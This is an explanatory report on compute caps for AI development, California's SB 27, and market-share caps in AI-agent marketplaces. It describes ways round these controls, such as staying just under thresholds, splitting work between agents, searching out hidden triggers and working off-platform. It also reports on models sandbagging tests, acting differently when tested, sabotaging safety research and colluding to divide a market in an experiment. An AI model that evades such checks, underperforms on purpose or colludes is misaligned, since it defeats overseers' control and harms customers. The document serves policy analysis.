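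*Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026), an article from HedgeCo.Net, reports that Bridgewater has since held informal talks with US politicians of both parties about the 5% threshold and a 35% tax on AI use. Observers noted that smoother adoption of AI could benefit the fund's own investments. In July, Reuters reported on a more cautious note to clients, in which Jensen and his two co-chief investment officers wrote that regulation has a crucial role in reducing harm but could destabilise spending on AI by lowering returns or making them less certain. A published threshold could reduce some of that uncertainty, though a company near 5% might delay a data centre to stay below it.

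### Better algorithms

The main objection to limits on operations is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer design behind today's language models alone accounted for a factor of about seven. MIRI says more recent data suggest a faster trend.

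If the computation needed for a capability fell by a factor of three a year, one that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 3.7 × 10²² after three years. On the two-year assumptions, the hidden cluster of 16 H100s could then reach it in 27 days. The coalition could lower its limits in response, but the permitted cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to five after one year and two after another, and inspectors would soon have to look for ordinary computers.

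The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues dislike the ban but think the ceiling would fail without it. The ban is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a new algorithm can fit on a laptop and discovering one leaves much less evidence than building a data centre.

Anthropic has provided some evidence of how far algorithms have come. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, discusses a post on X from 4 December 2026 by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders. He wrote that Anthropic had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train "most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that had advanced the frontier. He clarified that the figure included the training that follows a model's initial training on text. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese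 newspaper 自由時報, adds that he attributed much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms.

According to the blog of software developer Willison (2025), Anthropic said in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. Most of the 2026 models may well be bigger than Sonnet 3.7 and still fall below that threshold.

The pseudonymous author backslashN calls the figure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

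Vladimir Nesov points out in the same discussion that a claim about "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more computation. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods save a factor of three, an equally capable model would still need 10²⁶. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large run, delayed until January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are an outsider's guesses, but they are consistent with AI companies using better algorithms to get more from large runs as well as to make small ones cheaper.

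The figure causes more problems for trigger thresholds than for MIRI's ceiling. A law that regulated only individual models above 10²⁶ would miss most of Anthropic's releases in 2026. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because its definition of a large frontier developer covers any company with sufficient revenue and at least one model above the line. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, argues that such laws should go further and target large developers instead of particular models.

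MIRI's ceiling is 100 times lower than 10²⁶. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, they would close that gap in a little over four years. Anthropic used considerably less than 10²⁶ in many cases, so the gap would close sooner for some models. If the research ban failed, a ceiling would delay today's level of capability by a few years at most, which might still help a government that needed time to prepare.

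### Why regulators still count operations

Defenders of compute limits can accept all this and reply that the other inputs are harder to count. Chips are expensive physical objects from a handful of manufacturers, and a regulator can estimate the size of a run before it starts, but there is no equivalent measure for ideas. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* adds that many of the basic ideas in AI date from the 1950s and 1960s, but researchers lacked the computing resources to carry them out. Compute was the main constraint for decades, though that does not prove it will remain so.

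Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested pretraining loss as another measure. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. Developers could agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

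Loss has the advantage of reflecting better algorithms, since a model that learns more from the same number of operations has a lower loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks, in particular that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A developer could stay within a loss limit and put its effort into that stage, whereas a limit on total operations would cover both stages. An outside inspector would also need access to the model to check its loss.

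### Copying and thinking for longer

A developer can also avoid a long training run through distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a larger, stronger one. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of answers takes 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, below even MIRI's threshold for monitoring. In 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model, to train a set of smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests.

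When a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's answers, the operations that trained the stronger model don't count toward the smaller one's total. A regulator could add them, but then almost any company that trained a model on a leading chatbot's answers would exceed the ceiling. Copying undermines rules meant to stop capabilities from spreading more than rules meant to stop the frontier from advancing, because the copier needs a stronger model to learn from. MIRI's ceiling would stop developers from training new stronger models by scale alone, but many existing models would remain available to copy.

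Compute used after training is harder to limit with a ceiling on training runs. A model can often solve a harder problem if it generates a long chain of reasoning first, or if many copies attempt it. Caputo (2025) warns in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI largely assume that capability comes from larger initial training runs, even as companies are turning to reasoning at the time of use.

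Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10²⁴ operations to generate 5 trillion tokens. OpenRouter's customers used 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026. If that model had processed them all, it would have performed more than 30 times as many operations in a week as MIRI would allow in a training run.

A limit on chips held covers running models as well as training them, which is a strong argument for limiting holdings and not only training runs. But it would also restrict harmless work, since a chip used to answer customers' questions counts the same as one used to help design a more powerful model. MIRI's draft mostly does not restrict running existing models, because in August 2025 they did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Agents can now do much longer tasks than they could then.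 Scher and colleagues say that once AI can automate a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, and that this would require more invasive measures.

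## Limits on the share of compute used for AI research

A government that wants to slow AI development can limit the share of a developer's compute that goes to improving AI, instead of restricting everything that people do with existing models.

A developer that wanted faster progress used to need more researchers, and good ones are scarce. Once AI agents can do much of the work, the developer can instead run as many copies of them as its chips allow. Experiments and training runs need the same chips, so a limit on research compute restricts agents, experiments and training together, but leaves the developer free to use its other chips for customers. Supporters mainly want to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then build their own.

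OpenAI used half of its compute for research and training in 2025, which comes to about 870,000 H100 equivalents on Epoch AI's December estimate. A 20% cap would reduce that to 348,000, but the limit would rise as OpenAI's total compute grew. If the total doubled every year, the cap would allow 870,000 again after about 16 months.

A cut in compute would probably slow research by a smaller percentage than the cut itself, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first and would have a strong reason to find ways to run the rest with less compute.

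### California's SB 27

California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. The bill's main limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", according to Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The term means a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

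The bill would cap the percentage of its compute that such a developer may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The percentage is still blank.

It would also impose a delay, and it leaves the length of that blank too. For a set period after last changing a frontier model's weights (its parameters), a developer could only train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or run it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to make material improvements to the design or training of frontier models. Any change to the weights would restart the delay. A developer that updates its model every month would therefore have to set aside a fixed copy and wait for the delay to end. With a 90-day delay, its researchers would always work with a version between three and four months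 old.

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the pace of AI progress in other ways and require that a minimum share of compute go to reducing risks. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options. It would also reconsider the cap and the delay every quarter, so the numbers in the bill might not last long. This makes the limits easier to correct but gives the office a great deal of power over a few companies.

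Developers would have to publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and customers. The reports would include staff surveys, with questions on how much AI speeds up employees' work.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A court could order a developer to comply and fine it up to $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each day of each violation. The percentage, which is also blank, matters because at $1 million a day, a single violation that lasted a year would cost at most $365 million, which a developer with a research budget of $20 billion might be willing to pay.

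| Date | What happens under SB 27 |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | The research cap and the delay take effect |
| July 2027 | The emergency office may set further limits |
| 1 October 2028 | Independent checks of the monthly reports begin |

The April date is very ambitious. The legislature starts work in earnest only on 4 January, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. A new California law normally takes effect in the January after it passes, so SB 27 would have to pass as an urgency measure to take effect in April, which needs two thirds of the votes in each house.

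### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project had already suggested numbers for such limits in August 2026, in *How to pace the US frontier*. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had just asked the US government, in an open letter, to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project responded with tentative proposals for rules within the United States.

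One proposal sets minimum shares of compute instead of a maximum. A developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers. At least another 25% would have to go to safety research, and the developer would either publish that research or donate the compute for it to outside non-profits. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.

The publication requirement is meant to address the difficulty of distinguishing safety research from capability research. Much research makes a model both safer and more capable, and a developer knows far more about its experiments than an inspector does. If the developer has to publish everything it learns with its safety compute, it pays the full cost of any capability research it does with that compute but shares the benefit with its competitors. An inspector then mostly has to check that the developer published the work,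 rather than decide whether it was safety research.

Publication could also make the safety research less useful. A developer would hesitate to run experiments on its best production code if it had to publish them, so it might study older systems that matter less. The group would allow some secrecy, such as for code that reveals a model's design. It would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it only if the arrangement worked.

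The customer minimum has a loophole too. A developer could sell computing time to an outside firm that used it to generate training data, then buy the data back. To close the loophole, the group would ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. SB 27 instead sets a maximum for research computing, so nobody has to prove that every customer is genuine, but an inspector still has to identify which computing is research.

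The group estimated the effect of its minimums using its own forecasting model of AI progress, with the median assumptions of two of its forecasters. It assumed that the rules begin once AI has fully automated software engineering, and that the published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Developers would thus have the equivalent of 10% of compute for capability research.

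In the model, most of the extra time from fixed shares comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group considers this a serious drawback because it expects the greatest danger later, when better AI could also get more safety research done in the extra time. These results depend heavily on guesses, such as the 5% for spillovers, and cannot be checked against a past case because AI has not yet gone through the whole process the model describes.

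An alternative in the same paper would allow AI to conduct or assist research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. In the paper's model, this rule leads to faster progress than the minimum shares do while AI is weak, and slower progress once it is strong.

In August the group recommended choosing either the minimum shares or the nine-month rule. SB 27 has both a share limit and a delay. Lifland and colleagues now think the two work well together, because the limit slows research immediately and the delay has more effect once AI does the research itself. They hope the bill might gain a year or so, but call that figure quite optimistic.

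The group's preferred long-term system would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below, for example, 1% a month. A company could then move faster if it had good evidence that its work was safe. But these estimates would be subjective, and a government could use them against a company it disliked. Fixed shares of compute would be much harder to misuse in this way.

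### How long a new model should wait

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also supports a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, he argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including risk assessments, outside testing and a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

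Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) leads with this delay, which may well cost the company more than the 14-day wait.

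An invented example shows why the length matters. A developer builds five models in succession, each doing the research for the next. The first takes 180 days. In the fast case, each later model takes half as long as the one before, and in the slow case every model takes 180 days. The developer must wait four times, once before each later model.

| Wait for each new model | Time to build five models, fast case | Time to build five models, slow case |
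|---|---|---|
| None | 349 days | 900 days |
| 14 days, as at Anthropic | 405 days (16% longer) | 956 days (6% longer) |
| 90 days, Amodei's upper figure for the law | 709 days (103% longer) | 1,260 days (40% longer) |
| 270 days, about nine months | 1,429 days (310% longer) | 1,980 days (120% longer) |

The table overstates the delay, because older models and human researchers would keep working during each wait. But it illustrates an advantage the AI Futures Project claims for the rule, that it has the largest effect where progress is fastest. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would have less reason to object to the delay, since they would expect it to have little effect.

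A delay also gives a developer more time to examine a model before relying on it. A capable but untrustworthy model could sabotage safety research or try to pass its own goals on to its successor, and a delay postpones its chance to do so. Two weeks is probably too short to find a problem that the developer's ordinary tests missed. Anthropic can also abandon its own delay whenever a competitor gets ahead, which is a good reason to want a law.

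### Ways around the bill

Lifland and colleagues list many weaknesses in SB 27, but they support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project. In nearly all their criticisms, they argue for a stricter bill. Someone who thinks the state should not control the pace of research at all would object to much more.

Their main worry is that the cap and the delay cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could do its research with smaller models, and they believe algorithms are improving so fast that a new model below the threshold could outperform the older, larger ones that the delay allows. Whether this is right depends on how much compute was used to train the older models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year. At that rate, a new model needs about two years of progress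 to match one trained with ten times as much compute, and less than eight months to match one trained with twice as much. With a 90-day delay, the loophole would then work only if the older models were just slightly above the threshold.

However, progress may be faster than that, and a developer could distil its newest large model into a small one, which might then do much of the research that the large one could not yet do. The bill restricts what developers may do with a new model's output, but Lifland and colleagues find the definition of the delay somewhat vague, and a developer would surely test its limits. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for small models.

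The exemption also affects which developers are covered, because only research spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts towards the $1 billion. A developer that moved enough of its work to smaller models might escape the cap.

SB 27 counts compute in operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of Nvidia's older A100 chips and newer H100s, and uses only the A100s for research. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a little under a third of an H100's speed, so research takes 24% of the developer's capacity. If the developer instead counts each chip's top speed in any floating-point format, the H100's figure doubles because it supports an 8-bit format, which the A100 lacks. Research then takes only 14% of capacity, so the developer would comply with a 20% cap that it would have breached under the first method, even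 though it uses its chips in the same way.

Developers could also use start-ups to get around the limit. A small company could immediately use a large developer's newest model for AI research, and the compute it used would not count as the developer's. Lifland and colleagues worry that the developer would end up with the results. The August proposal's ban on buying AI-generated data would help, but a developer could still buy the start-up or hire its staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection's. To close this loophole, the rule for attributing compute would have to cover research done for a developer's benefit, but it might then also cover independent companies that merely publish useful work.

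For the first 18 months, nobody outside the company would have to check the figures in its monthly reports, and the regulator would have no power to audit them. This is a serious flaw when a developer can choose how it measures. Those 18 months would end in October 2028, and by then the period that the cap's supporters care about most may have passed. The median forecasts of Lifland and his co-authors for a superhuman AI researcher all fall in 2027, and the earliest is in May, a month after the cap would begin. Becker has said the cost of independent evaluation is still undecided.

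### Opponents, Congress and China

*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects early reactions to SB 27, most of them favourable and several from employees of companies the bill would restrict. One exception was Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, who worried about using fractions of compute as a limit but supported other parts of the bill. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but expects "very good objections to its key provisions". He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he would have feared that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively.

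The technology industry generally objects to state AI laws. In November, before Becker introduced the bill, the trade group CCIA argued for one national rulebook, after technology companies had lost that fight in the US Senate and in Connecticut (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The argument is stronger against SB 27 than against most state laws, because a developer can't easily run one research programme for California and another for everywhere else. California would in effect set the pace of research for the whole country. Many of the largest AI data centres are also in other states, and a developer might well challenge California's authority over how it uses them.

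Congress could settle the matter before the courts do. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, which has not yet been formally introduced, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

Another federal draft, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it would leave stronger state laws in place, but that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A limit on capability growth would cover gains from better algorithms, which a cap on compute misses. But it would require a reliable measure of capability, and developers would have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors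 could probably detect this, for instance by training a model further on research tasks and seeing whether it suddenly improves.

Foreign competition is the harder problem, because neither California nor Congress can cap a Chinese developer's research. The AI Futures Project replies that a slower American frontier would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. That is plausible for a company close behind, but the effect would shrink as the company caught up. Scher and colleagues put the American lead at about six months, so a rule that delayed American progress by the year Lifland and colleagues hope for could eliminate the whole lead.

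Amodei and the AI Futures Project draw opposite conclusions from this. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) answers in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. On either view, a national limit on research can gain only limited time, and its value depends on how governments and developers use that time.

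### The effect on competition between developers

A limit that applies to all the leading developers can help those that would like to be more careful but fear falling behind, because each loses less by slowing down if the others must slow down too. White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the launch of SB 27, said companies are neglecting basic safety practices because none will risk losing ground.

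A uniform percentage cap affects developers unequally, however. Suppose a leader has a million chips and uses half of them for research, while a challenger with few customers has 400,000 and uses 90%. The challenger has 360,000 research chips, or 72% as many as the leader. Under a 20% cap, the leader may use 200,000 and the challenger 80,000, or only 40% as many. The HHI of their research compute rises from about 5,130 to 5,920. A cap on the number of research chips would have the opposite effect, and a limit of 200,000 per company would make the two equal.

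The challenger would also have to find another use for its other 320,000 chips. It could cut its prices to attract customers, which would benefit those customers, or rent the chips to another company. If the leader rented them, its total would rise to 1.32 million chips and its research allowance to 264,000, so the cap would have helped it pull further ahead.

SB 27 exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion a year on frontier research from both the cap and the delay. These companies could partly catch up with the leaders while the leaders slowed down. But a company whose spending approached $1 billion would have a good reason to stay below that threshold, or to sell itself to a developer that already had a large allowance.

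The delay probably does more than the cap to prevent one company from having exclusive use of the best AI, which Davidson and colleagues see as one route to a coup. A developer earns nothing from a new model that it neither sells nor uses for research, so the delay encourages it to release the model to customers first. But it could still keep the model to itself until the delay ended, and SB 27 would not limit its total compute. A company that bought half of the world's AI chips would comply with the research cap as long as it used enough of them for other work.

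## Caps built into marketplaces for AI agents

SB 27 would rely on developers to measure and report their own compute. A marketplace where agents trade doesn't need such reports, because its software processes every transaction. Like the body that runs India's payment network, it can calculate market shares from its own records. It can also refuse any transaction that would put a seller over the limit.

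Suppose a marketplace caps each owner's agents at a combined 30% of the last 1,000 jobs. When a buyer picks a bid, the software looks up who owns the bidding agent, counts the recent jobs that all of that owner's agents have won, and works out what their share would be with this job included. If the share is 30% or less, the sale goes through. Otherwise, the software passes the job to the next best bidder, or makes the owner wait or pay a higher fee. An owner at the limit can win a new job only when one of its old ones drops out of the last 1,000.

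The rule can also hurt the buyer, since the next best bidder may be slower or more expensive. It needs an exemption for new marketplaces, because whoever wins the first job has 100% of the business.

### AgentCity's fairness score

*AgentCity* proposes a marketplace that would run on a blockchain and limit the concentration of task assignments, using a measure based on the HHI. The design needs a limit because its bidding rules favour agents that have already done well. Quality makes up 60% of a bid's score and price 40%. Quality is the agent's reputation, from 0 to 1, multiplied by how well its skills fit the job. Every agent starts with a reputation of 0.5. Suppose a newcomer bids against an agent with a reputation of 0.9, and both have skills that fit the job perfectly. If the established agent asks for 80% of the buyer's budget, the newcomer has to ask for less than 20% to win.

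Before a contract takes effect, a system-provided agent called the Regulator calculates a fairness score:

fairness = 1,000 × (1 − (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min))

H is the HHI of the producers' shares of tasks, as a fraction. With p producers, H_min is 1/p, the value when all have equal shares, and H_max is 1. The score is therefore 1,000 for equality and 0 for a monopoly. By default, the software rejects a contract if the score is below 600, and only the humans in charge can change that floor.

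One producer can hold the largest share when the others divide the rest equally. If the leader's share is s, the fraction in the formula becomes ((ps − 1)/(p − 1))². A score of at least 600 requires this to be no more than 0.4, so

s ≤ (1 + (p − 1)√0.4) / p

| Number of producers | Most that one can hold | Most that two equal leaders can hold together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 100% |
| 10 | 67% | 96% |
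| 15 | 66% | 94% |
| 100 | 64% | 90% |
| Unlimited | 63% | 89% |

According to the paper, the floor limits any one producer to about 63% of tasks when there are at least 15 producers, and gives more protection as the number of producers grows. But the paper's formula gives a limit of 66% for 15 producers, and adding any number of others lowers it by less than three points. The floor also does little to stop a small group from taking all the work. If three producers out of a hundred shared all the tasks equally, they would score 673 and pass. In a large marketplace, the floor permits an HHI of about 4,000, more than twice the level that American authorities consider highly concentrated.

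A producer can't tell from its own records whether it is within the limit. In a market of 15 producers, a leader with a 60% share passes if the other 14 have equal shares. If the leader still has 60% but one rival has 30%, the score drops to 588 and the contract fails.

The paper presents the rule as a defence against Sybil attacks, but an owner can raise the score by splitting work between agents. Among 15 producers, one with 80% of the tasks scores at most 383. If its owner divides that work equally between two agents, the score can rise to 722. The second agent needs a deposit of 1,000 units (about $250 at the rate in one of the paper's examples), refundable when the agent leaves. The design records a human owner for every agent, so the software could combine each owner's agents before calculating the score, but the formula counts each producer separately.

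Even the paper's worked example doesn't fit the formula. Two producers split five assignments three to two. That split should score 960, but the paper gives 780.

There is no evidence yet on how the rule performs, as the paper's two experiments were still in progress and it reports no results. The main experiment was to consist of 40 runs, each with 200 agents and 200 rounds, and the second was to use up to 1,000 agents. None of the 25 hypotheses listed for the experiments tests the fairness floor.

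### Quotas, rising fees and circuit breakers

Tomašev and colleagues propose tools that respond to sudden changes as well as to size. They leave the numbers open, but together the tools would work roughly like this:

1. Monitoring software tracks how often agents trade, who uses the compute, and how quickly agents create new tools or further agents.
2. If trading accelerates sharply or one collective starts to monopolise a resource, a circuit breaker raises the cost of its transactions or limits how many requests it can send.
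3. If the collective crosses a capability threshold, for example through its hold on compute or a sudden jump in test results, the platform quarantines its agents and gives them strict resource quotas.
4. In an emergency, the platform pauses all non-essential trading or disables risky tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves.
5. Normal trading resumes once analysts have identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

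A transaction fee of 0.6 cents per request will stop a collective that earns 0.5 cents from each request and wants only the income. A collective that wants control of the market may accept the loss until its money runs out, but a quota restricts it however much it can pay.

Circuit breakers are better at catching sudden growth than slow growth. A collective that gained one percentage point a month would go from 10% of a market to 60% in a little over four years, perhaps without setting off a breaker. A cap on market share would stop the collective at the limit however slowly it grew.

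An attacker could also set off a breaker on purpose by provoking harmless anomalies, as *AgentCity* acknowledges. Its system freezes an agent that behaves unusually, for instance by using its tools more than 40 times in one task, and a few freezes within 20 minutes halt the whole project. One of the paper's remedies is to tolerate more freezes from agents with good reputations, up to six for the best and three for the worst. This makes the attack harder but gives the most leeway to the agents most likely to dominate.

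### Hidden triggers

Agents could stay just under fixed thresholds, for example by spacing out their trades to avoid a circuit breaker. To catch them, Tomašev and colleagues propose to hide the triggers and keep changing them, as auditors do with their tests.

Whether staying just under a threshold is a problem depends on what the threshold is for. An operator that holds 29.9% of a market complies with a 30% cap. But if a threshold for bursts of trades serves only to detect collusion, agents that spread out the same trades can stay under it and still collude.

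A trigger that never changes won't stay secret for long. If an agent knows only that a breaker trips somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000 trades an hour, it can find the exact number in about ten trials by halving the range each time. Changing the number prevents this, but operators can still avoid suspension by staying below the lowest possible trigger. Suppose a platform picks a new market-share trigger each week, at random between 25% and 35%, and suspends anyone above it for that week. An operator with 25% can always trade, while one with 30% is suspended about half the time and averages 15%. If operators know the range, the hidden trigger works much like a published cap of 25%.

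If operators don't know the range, the secrecy is unfair to them. They can't plan their growth, and honest ones will probably hold back more than the platform needs them to. They also can't tell whether the platform treats them as it treats their rivals, which matters most when the platform runs agents of its own. Tomašev and colleagues want tamper-proof records of what agents do but would withhold the details of the monitoring from the agents.

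One compromise is to copy auditing, where the accounting rules are public and the auditor hides only which entries it will check. A platform could publish its cap and penalties but keep the timing and methods of its checks secret. If some triggers must also stay secret, the platform could give them in advance to the independent overseers that Tomašev and colleagues recommend, who could then confirm that it hadn't changed a trigger to catch a particular operator.

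### An experiment with enforced rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether public rules with automatic penalties can stop language models from dividing up a market. Two firms, each run by a model, repeatedly chose how much to make of two products, and higher total output lowered prices. The models could not talk to each other, but they saw up to 30 rounds of past results and kept notes. In earlier research with this kind of market, each firm came to specialise in one product and left the other to its rival.

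The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions prohibited collusion and market division, but nobody enforced the ban. In the third, a program monitored output and concentration and penalised firms that crossed fixed thresholds. The penalties began with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, and could end in suspension. A firm that diversified again could earn relief.

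The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings played 15 times under each condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition. The researchers rated collusion from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the level expected from firms that don't cooperate.

| | No rules | Written ban only | Enforced rules |
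|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (rating of 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above the expected level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average rating by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rules, a very large effect, and by 1.21 compared with the written ban. The rating fell in all six pairings. The ban alone made no reliable difference, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. This is a good reason not to rely on a cap that exists only in an agent's instructions.

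The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one penalty in 81 of the 90 runs. Part of the fall in profit therefore comes from the fines, so the fall doesn't measure how much customers gained. The program also penalised much the same patterns that were used to rate collusion, so the firms may have learned to avoid those patterns in particular.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds. Their experiment is a weak test of this, because the published examples of notices to firms describe the kinds of behaviour the program monitors but omit the numbers that trigger a penalty. The experiment is also limited because its market had only two firms and no new entrants, and its models were small and are now old.

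The rules were also looser than most market-share caps. To qualify for relief, firms had to bring the HHI down to 0.65 or less, which would still let one of them make 77% of a product.

### Budgets that grow as an agent passes tests

A marketplace can also set a separate limit for each agent, based on how reliable that agent has proved. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes levels of permission, from small pre-approved jobs to creating sub-agents and self-modification, with a higher budget ceiling at each level.

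An agent's level depends on its lowest score across three sets of tests. The tests measure whether it follows instructions when the prompt gives more or less detail, whether it rejects invented facts, and whether it changes its position when challenged over an ethical dilemma. If the pass marks for the first three levels were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, an agent with scores of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.60 would stay at the first level.

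Certified scores also shrink with time. At 2% a month, a score of 0.75 would fall below 0.7 after about three and a half months, and the agent would have to take the tests again. The platform runs random checks between tests, and any change to the model cancels its certificate.

Baxi offers proofs of three guarantees under idealised assumptions, but has not tested the system in a simulation or a pilot.

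The first guarantee is that an agent's exposure, the total penalties attached to its current contracts, never exceeds the ceiling for its level. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the platform enforces the ceiling, and Baxi leaves the method of enforcement to later work. The guarantee applies to each agent separately, so an operator with 50 certified copies would have 50 times the ceiling.

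The second is that agents earn more by becoming more robust than by becoming more capable. Baxi assumes that there is demand for work at every level, that higher levels pay better, and that no more agents qualify for a higher level than for a lower one. The profit formula also divides the work at each level equally among the agents that qualify, so a more capable agent can't win extra jobs. Real buyers would presumably choose the more capable of two agents with the same certificate.

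The third guarantee, that the economy's average safety never falls as it grows, doesn't follow from the proof. The proof shows that a newcomer makes a positive contribution, but a positive contribution can still lower an average. Suppose existing agents have a total exposure of $100,000 and an average robustness of 0.9. If a newcomer with a robustness of 0.6 takes on another $100,000, the average drops to 0.75.

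The tests could also increase concentration. Baxi acknowledges that they take a lot of computing, and a large operator could spread that cost over more business than a small one. Agents might also be able to game the tests. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research suggesting that models can behave differently when they infer they are being tested. Baxi would change the questions regularly and have at least three different models mark the answers, which makes memorising answers harder but doesn't stop an agent from recognising a test.

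### Business outside the platform

A marketplace can measure and refuse only the business that passes through it. An operator with 20% of the sales on one platform may have 70% of the same trade elsewhere, and the platform's software would still let it grow. If the software refuses a job, the operator can do the work privately for the customer. The platform's records would then show the cap working even though the operator's real share had not changed.

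The platform also loses its fee when that happens, which gives a private company a reason to set a loose cap. *AgentCity* charges 2% by default, and its example economy handles $1 million of work a month. A producer with 60% of that work accounts for $12,000 of the $20,000 in monthly fees.

Tomašev and colleagues would keep the market in a controlled environment, separate from the open internet and real financial systems. Complete separation would make limits much harder to escape, but agents are useful largely because they can affect the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour a few monitored connections, and acknowledge that each one could leak. A quota on the platform's own compute also does little to limit a collective that can rent chips elsewhere.

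Some work may never enter such a market. Baxi's design accepts only tasks whose results a machine can check, which excludes most strategic advice and creative work. Baxi compares work inside and outside the market to regulated exchanges and private trading in finance, and expects the reliability of certified agents to draw valuable work into the regulated part. Reliability may attract customers with a lot to lose, but an operator that has reached its cap has an incentive to take further work outside the market.

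The platform described in *AgentCity* records which agent did each job but can't verify what happens inside the agent's software. Fifteen producers with equal shares would get a perfect fairness score even if they all ran on the same model.

A cap on sellers also does not restrict the company that runs the marketplace. A company that handled 90% of all trade between agents could keep every seller below a 5% share and still set the fees that all of them pay. Only an outside rule, such as the European duties for gatekeepers, could restrict that company.

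## Detecting breaches and enforcing a cap

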